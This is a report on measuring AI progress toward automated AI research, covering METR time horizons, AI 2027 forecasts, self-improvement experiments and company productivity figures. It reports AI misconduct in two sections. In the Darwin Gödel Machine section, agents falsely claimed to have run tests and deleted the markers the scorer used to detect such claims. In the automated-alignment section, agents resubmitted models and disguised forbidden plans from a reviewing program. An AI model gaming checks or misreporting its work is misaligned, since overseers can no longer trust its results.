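| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

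Both columns use mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though no system had become more capable. The row for the whole period since 2019 is a less direct test of the new tasks because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. METR publishes no confidence interval for the 89-day rate.

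Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. A work-month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, or 3.8 doublings. At 89 days each, those doublings would take about 11 months and AI would reach a month-long horizon in January 2027, whereas at 196.5 days each they would take just over two years, until early 2028. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation, made when the best horizon was under two hours, gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

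As with Cotra's biological anchors, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours instead of 12, the faster trend would reach a work-month only about ten weeks later.

### How much the individual numbers can bear

The 80% horizon is often more relevant than the 50% horizon, because an employer would not keep an engineer who failed at half of her assignments. The logistic curve gives it as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, which has an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Reaching a work-month from there would take a little over seven doublings, or about 21 months at the fast rate and almost four years at the slow one. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring 80% reliability mainly makes the projected date later.

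Few of METR's tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and none is longer than 30 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts measured human times for 96 of the 162 tasks that last longer than a few seconds.

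There are so few tasks that a handful can change a result. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks whose details are public, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR accepts that the scores look legitimate.

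The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they look, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

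Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted logistic curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that favoured flatter curves. Removing it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

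How METR scores cheating also matters, because on a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, a small change in success rate has a large effect on the time horizon. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If reviewers accepted enough disputed runs to raise Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would roughly double to 24 hours. For a model that cheats often enough, a decision about what counts as cheating could therefore add or remove about seven months of progress at the old rate.

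The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction in one test. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

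A steady doubling time still doesn't mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses METR's data using new statistical models and examines how useful horizons are for measuring capability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but they may not be equally hard. If the second is harder, models whose horizons keep doubling on schedule are improving faster than the straight line suggests. The next tenfold increase could be harder still, and a line fitted to past data can't show whether it will be.

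The most serious limit is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they were improving at a similar pace on both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks from its own staff's work that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, Opus 4.6 had succeeded on half of METR's tasks that would take a person 12 hours.

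METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) returned to the measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. This counts against reading the trend as a countdown to automated research, since deciding what to test is a large part of research.

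### How AI 2027 got its dates

About two weeks after METR announced its trend, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027, and its supplements explain the dates.

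Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when the company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In one method, they estimated the 80% horizon such a system would need and extended METR's trend to that length. In another, they estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for each way the real job is harder, such as larger codebases and less feedback. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027.

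From there, AI 2027 estimated how long each further stage would take if only people worked on it, then divided by a multiplier for how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress. The multiplier was 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers, 250 for a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for a general superintelligence. A stage that would take people ten years would take two years with a multiplier of 5 and less than five months with a multiplier of 25. This is how the scenario fits decades of human research into the last nine months of 2027.

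There is much less evidence for the multipliers than for the trend. No superhuman coder existed to measure, so AI 2027 had to rely on judgement. It gives a large workforce of extremely fast coders a multiplier of only 5 because it accounts for the objection, raised by Cotra's readers in 2022, that research is also limited by computing power. But whether the later stages take months or years depends on whether the right multiplier is 5 or 1.5, and METR's trend provides no evidence about that.

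The title also misled many readers. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. For the superhuman coder, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

### The dispute over the growth curve

The coder forecast gave considerable weight to the possibility that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

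$$t_n = T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

months, which is always less than 10*T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticised this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that on such a curve, the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today. If the 80% horizon is now 15 minutes, reaching a work-month takes 9.4 doublings, or 28 months. If the horizon were only 15 seconds, sixty times shorter, the same curve would reach a work-month in 36 months, just eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be 27 months. He added that the curve fitted METR's past data badly when run backwards, and he found places where the code did not match its written description.

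Lifland corrected some of the errors but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon has to reach infinity in a finite time. That can't happen with a constant doubling time, so the doubling time must shrink at some point. This is a good argument about the end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the doubling time had begun to shrink by 2025 or that 10% is the right amount.

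The data available at the time supported the critic. METR compared curves using data from models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth since 2024 has been faster, which could be the start of a curve like the one in *AI 2027* or a single step up to a new constant rate. Telling the two apart takes several more doublings of task length, but METR's tasks could measure lengths only up to about 16 hours.

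Within months, progress had fallen behind the curve in *AI 2027*. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted that GPT-5 had just reached an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario put it at four hours by the end of 2025. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached little more than an hour. Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, and the best score was about 75%.

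Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued in November 2026 that the scenario's curve dramatically overestimates the length of research task that AI can complete, based on data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Part of the gap arises because the curve extends a trend in tidy, automatically scored tasks, while the companies' figures describe untidy ones. But the untidy tasks are the ones that matter for a forecast about automating research. Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. A constant difference in difficulty cannot explain that slower growth.

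Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. On the quantities they could measure, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65%, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder become 35, which moves that milestone from March 2027 to about March 2028. This is a respectable result for a forecast that many people had dismissed as science fiction, even allowing for self-grading. But the predictions for 2025 were the easier ones. The scenario's boldest claims concern what happens after coding is automated, and events in 2025 could not test them.

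### Longer in 2025, shorter in 2026

Forecasters who had expected a burst of progress in 2025 became more cautious during the year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and saw no very large jump despite much more reinforcement learning and several much bigger training runs.

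Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave "around 2030" as his usual answer. At the end of December, AI Futures released a new model that forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. Most of the change came from the group's revised view that AI would speed up AI research less than they had assumed in the years before coding was fully automated. A smaller part came from what AI systems had failed to do.

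Within weeks the evidence moved the other way. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, describes forecasts that seemed much too conservative a month after they were made. The longest time horizon had been about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 was more than halfway there by February.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was now the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers.

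| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | early 2032 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |

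Lifland's median moved out by about two years and then most of the way back, all within twelve months. The milestones in his three rows are not identical, since the superhuman coder also had to be fast and cheap, but they are close enough to compare. A newspaper could have accurately reported in January that his timeline had lengthened and in April that it had shortened.

The April revision came partly from new models and the growing usefulness of coding agents, and partly from METR's enlarged set of tasks. The authors now assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, shorter than in December. The new tasks had steepened METR's trend largely by re-measuring models that were already out, so some of the shortening reflects a different, perhaps better, measurement rather than faster progress. These dates are for an automated coder, the point at which the multipliers in *AI 2027* begin to apply,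 and not for superintelligence. Someone who doubts the multipliers can accept mid-2028 for the coder and still expect superintelligence decades later.

The group revised its forecasts again from August 2026. In November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

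## Published experiments in which AI improved AI, 2016 to 2026

The multipliers in *AI 2027* were based on judgement, but researchers have published many experiments in which AI did part of the work of improving AI. The experiments differ in what the system could change, who set the goal, how the result was scored, and whether each gain helped to produce the next. The last difference matters most to Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion requires improvements that build on one another.

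### Searching for better networks

In November 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, in which one neural network designed others. The designer network produced a plan for an image classifier, including the size and number of the filters in each layer. A program built the classifier, trained it on a standard set of small photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs not used in training. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as the reward to improve the designer's plans. The experiment trained 12,800 classifiers, on up to 800 graphics chips at a time. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar kind.

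In a sense, AI was designing better AI ten years before Hinton said so. But people had chosen the goal and the components the search could use, and the winning network could only classify photographs, so it could not help with the next search.

The menu of possible designs also turned out to matter more than the search method. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that choosing designs at random from such a menu did about as well as leading search methods. Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) searched a much wider range of designs, built from basic mathematical operations, and rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, a technique people had used since the 1980s.

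### AlphaEvolve

Language models allow a search over whole programs, because a model that has learned from a great deal of code can suggest sensible changes to it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns a number.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
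3. Gemini models, Google's language models, propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
4. The scoring function runs each new version. Cheap tests come first, so that bad candidates fail quickly.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which also keeps some unusual ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The loop then repeats.

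One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices, which the chip has to cut into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for rules that made the kernel run faster on half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use, and Google tested the result on the other half. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

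Making the kernel 23% faster cut its running time by about 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve's rules for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the computing resources in its data centres. Both savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but neither changes the pace of AI research much.

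AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and made Gemini cheaper to train, so its gains can feed back into AlphaEvolve itself, unlike those in the 2016 experiment. But DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said they would take months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve. If every round saved another 1%, ten rounds would save less than 10%, and there is no reason to expect ten rounds of savings from one kernel.

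### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also published in May 2025, is a system that improves itself. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so the Darwin version relies on tests.

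The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it, including its prompts and its tools for viewing and editing files. The agent reads records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version is tested on a programming benchmark and joins an archive of agents if it still works. The next round can start from any agent in the archive, with better ones more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

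Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. When they had the original agent make every change, so that improvements to the agent could not make the editing better, the SWE-bench score reached 39%. When they removed the archive and always continued from the latest version, it reached 23%. The gap between 39% and the full system's 50% is some of the best public evidence that gains can accumulate, because agents that had become better at coding also seem to have become better at improving agents. But a run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so there were few repetitions, and much of the 11-point difference could be luck.

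The language model inside the agent, the rules for choosing parent agents and the benchmark never changed. The system was therefore making better use of a fixed model, which limits how much it can improve. Some agents also claimed to have run tests they hadn't run. Asked to fix this, one version removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, and received a perfect score without fixing the problem.

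### Models that edit weights

In two experiments published in November 2026, language models changed a model's weights directly. The language model read the weights, ran some tests, and wrote code that replaced some of the weights, rather than running a training program.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights. The small model tended to repeat itself on maths problems until it ran out of space. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could run it on practice problems up to 50 times. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers produced, and weakened the pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

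In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint led from the University of Illinois, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights edit itself. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems and a workspace for reading and changing its weights, and it could run itself 20 times. The workspace blocked ordinary training. In a separate task, the researchers replaced a small block of weights in a copy of the model with noise and asked the intact model to repair the copy.

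| Model doing the editing | Model edited | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | MATH-500, competition maths | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | GSM8K, school maths | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion weights | MATH-500 | 6.8% | 7.7% at best |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | Itself | 490 new maths problems | 57.2% | 63.8% at best |
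| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | Damaged copy of itself | 200 new maths problems | 0% | 33.0% |

Astra achieved the sixfold gain in the top row by stopping the small Qwen model from getting stuck in loops, which let it use mathematical ability it already had. The Gemma row supports this explanation, because Gemma rarely got stuck in loops and Astra could hardly improve its score. Much the same applies to the 27-billion-weight model. Its best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. That is a useful repair, but it isn't evidence that a model can give itself abilities it lacks.

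In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, said Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the article.

The gains in the Illinois preprint did not accumulate across sessions, although according to its abstract each edit improves on the last and accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. Every session began again from the original weights, so a new edit replaced the previous one rather than building on it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and the other three produced gains over the original of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. If the sessions were independent, three gains would come out in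 rising order one time in six by chance. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), another preprint on agents that edit their own weights, misreads the result as a model getting better at mathematics "over consecutive rewrites".

The claim that this ability "emerges with scale" also needs care. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. The largest model had several sessions on its own weights, but it withdrew its edit in the one that had the same answer-length limit as the other models' sessions. The repair task is better evidence, since all four sizes worked under the same limit and only the largest succeeded. It found the damaged part of the network by looking for abnormally large weights and capped them. It also trimmed 19 undamaged parts, which made the repair less effective. Capping the damaged part alone would have brought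 accuracy to 55%, close to the original 58.5%. The model that planned the repair was itself undamaged, so Fan and colleagues' comparison to a broken robot that fixes itself does not fit.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared. The obvious next experiment, which Fan and colleagues list as future work, is to let the edited model run the following session on itself.

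### AI and human experts against the clock

METR designed RE-Bench, published in November 2024, to show how AI compares with the people who do this work, which none of the results above does. It has seven research-engineering problems, such as making a kernel faster or predicting the best settings for a large training run from smaller runs. A program scores every solution on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong solution that METR prepared. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on the same problems.

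With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. These times are totals over several attempts, of which only the best counted. For people, 32 hours meant the best of four eight-hour attempts. The agents tried solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and one wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. People used extra time to understand the problem, but agents did best when their time was divided into many short attempts, which gave them more chances to be lucky.

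Both models date from 2024, so newer agents would almost certainly stay ahead of people for longer. The experiment still shows that a comparison at a single time budget can favour either side, depending on the budget chosen, and that people can keep an advantage on long work even when a program grades the answer.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's 2026 experiments gave agents more time and let them build on one another's results. The agents described in Section 1 worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

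For each kind, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a literature survey, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents posted their results and code on a shared forum and could copy from one another. Each team worked until its scores stopped rising, up to a limit of 48 hours.

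People chose the behaviours and the three to five benchmarks that measured each one. On a benchmark where the untrained model scores *b* and the trained model scores *s*, the share of the possible improvement is

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. The scoring program also rejected any model that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

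The agents' top methods worked for all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers asked 28 AI safety specialists, with 2.5 years' experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The specialists contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents cost around $130 for that time, plus the computing for each trial, while eight hours of a specialist's time cost $1,200.

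Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The specialists submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, against roughly four human ideas for each behaviour, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate a method's true performance. The result shows that a search with feedback can beat a single informed guess, but not that the agents had better ideas.

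The researchers also tested more directly whether the agents needed human direction. They started 30 runs from a specialist's idea and let the agents choose the starting point in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When a problem has a clear score, a good starting idea may not help much, because the search soon finds something comparable. The agents were not especially inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique.

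Gains accumulated within a run as agents extended the best code on the forum. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. Opus 4.8 itself did not get better at research, because the agents were improving much smaller models that took no part in the work.

In another experiment, closer to an AI working on its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the training worked,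 and the audit covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but cheating is fairly easy to catch on this task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment work is hard to supervise, so people and agents could overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

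### When no program can grade the answer

Every success so far had an automatic score, which fits the conclusion of Chen and colleagues that an improvement loop is only as good as its evaluator. The pattern could partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since experiments with an automatic score are easier to run and publish. There was no serious test on questions without such a score until Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was trained on. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional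 computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. This surprised the experts the team had surveyed beforehand, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents failed because they judged poorly what to do next.

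The agents tried their most ambitious ideas in small, weak experiments and gave up when these failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

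The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself. Across fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. It is unclear whether AI reviewers could provide the score that open-ended research lacks. Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

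These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the specialists' ideas in Anthropic's experiment, so it is unlikely that they failed because the model was too weak to do anything useful in AI research. The comparison doesn't show that the lack of a score caused their failures, because the questions were also much longer and broader, and the agents could not make 150 attempts. A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, which is evidence that the problems weren't specific to one model or tool.

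Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Blind review has problems too. In 2025, one of three papers by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 passed review at a conference workshop. But papers are easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and publicise the one that gets in. Review decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

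These rejections are weaker evidence against fast automation if most progress at AI companies comes from raising well-defined scores, because agents can already do much of that work and their poor judgement about research questions may matter little. The rejections count for more if progress depends on choosing the right questions, since the engineering that agents can do would then matter far less. The experiment could not measure which is the case, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

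### Felt and measured productivity

Most AI use in laboratories is less dramatic, with a person doing the work and an AI helping. A trial that METR published in July 2025 showed that people's own impressions of how much AI helps them can be very wrong.

Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, with which they had about five years' experience on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted before starting that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

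The slowdown itself may not generalise far, because the confidence interval ran from about 2% to about 39%, the tools are now old, and the participants needed little help with code they knew so well. Screen recordings showed them spending time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they accepted less than half of what it generated.

The more lasting result is the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured. They had done the tasks themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Watching code appear on the screen may make work feel fast and lead people to underestimate the time they spend correcting it. The economists and machine-learning experts METR consulted were even further off, predicting time savings of nearly 40%. This is a reason to be careful with self-reported productivity gains, including those from Anthropic's staff.

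METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the earlier study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The design had also begun to fail because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that programmers were probably getting more from AI than they had a year earlier, but that its data were too weak to show how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

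## 2026: what the AI companies report about their own models' work

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from records of their own staff's code, experiments and sessions with AI agents. This evidence was easier to get than METR's, because the companies already keep such records, while METR had to recruit programmers and persuade them to work without AI. The figures are the closest thing to direct evidence that AI is designing better AI, but they come from companies that sell the AI.

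| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Software that traces the origin of lines |
| Anthropic: lines merged per engineer per day | 1× in 2024 | 8×, second quarter of 2026 | A count |
| Anthropic: speed-up on a small training program | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 | A timer and correctness checks |
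| Anthropic: success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| Anthropic: better next step than a researcher who went astray | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude |
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Usage records |

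### Lines of code

Merging code means adding it to the shared version that a company runs. Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative because its tracing software misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

The two figures for code suggest that Claude's true share of merged code is above 80%. If the typical engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and a fifth of them are handwritten, she is writing 1.6 times as much by hand as she did then while also directing and reviewing Claude, which is hard to believe. Claude's share would have to be about 87% for her handwritten output to have stayed level. This is a rough check, since the 2024 total also included some automatically generated code.

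Even a share of 100% would not show how much faster the work gets done. If writing code took up 30% of a researcher's week and Claude did all of it instantly, the rest would still take 70% of the week, so she would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Line counts can also mislead, because a model may write more lines than a person would for the same job. Anthropic concedes that 8× is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

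Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

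Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it did not save four years of an engineer's time. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes which work a company does. Anthropic's poll avoids part of this problem by asking only about the kinds of project that people would have worked on anyway, but to answer, they had to imagine working without AI, and most had not worked that way for some time.

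### The training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same engineering test. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. If the starting program took an hour, Claude Opus 4's version would take about 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take a little over one minute. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

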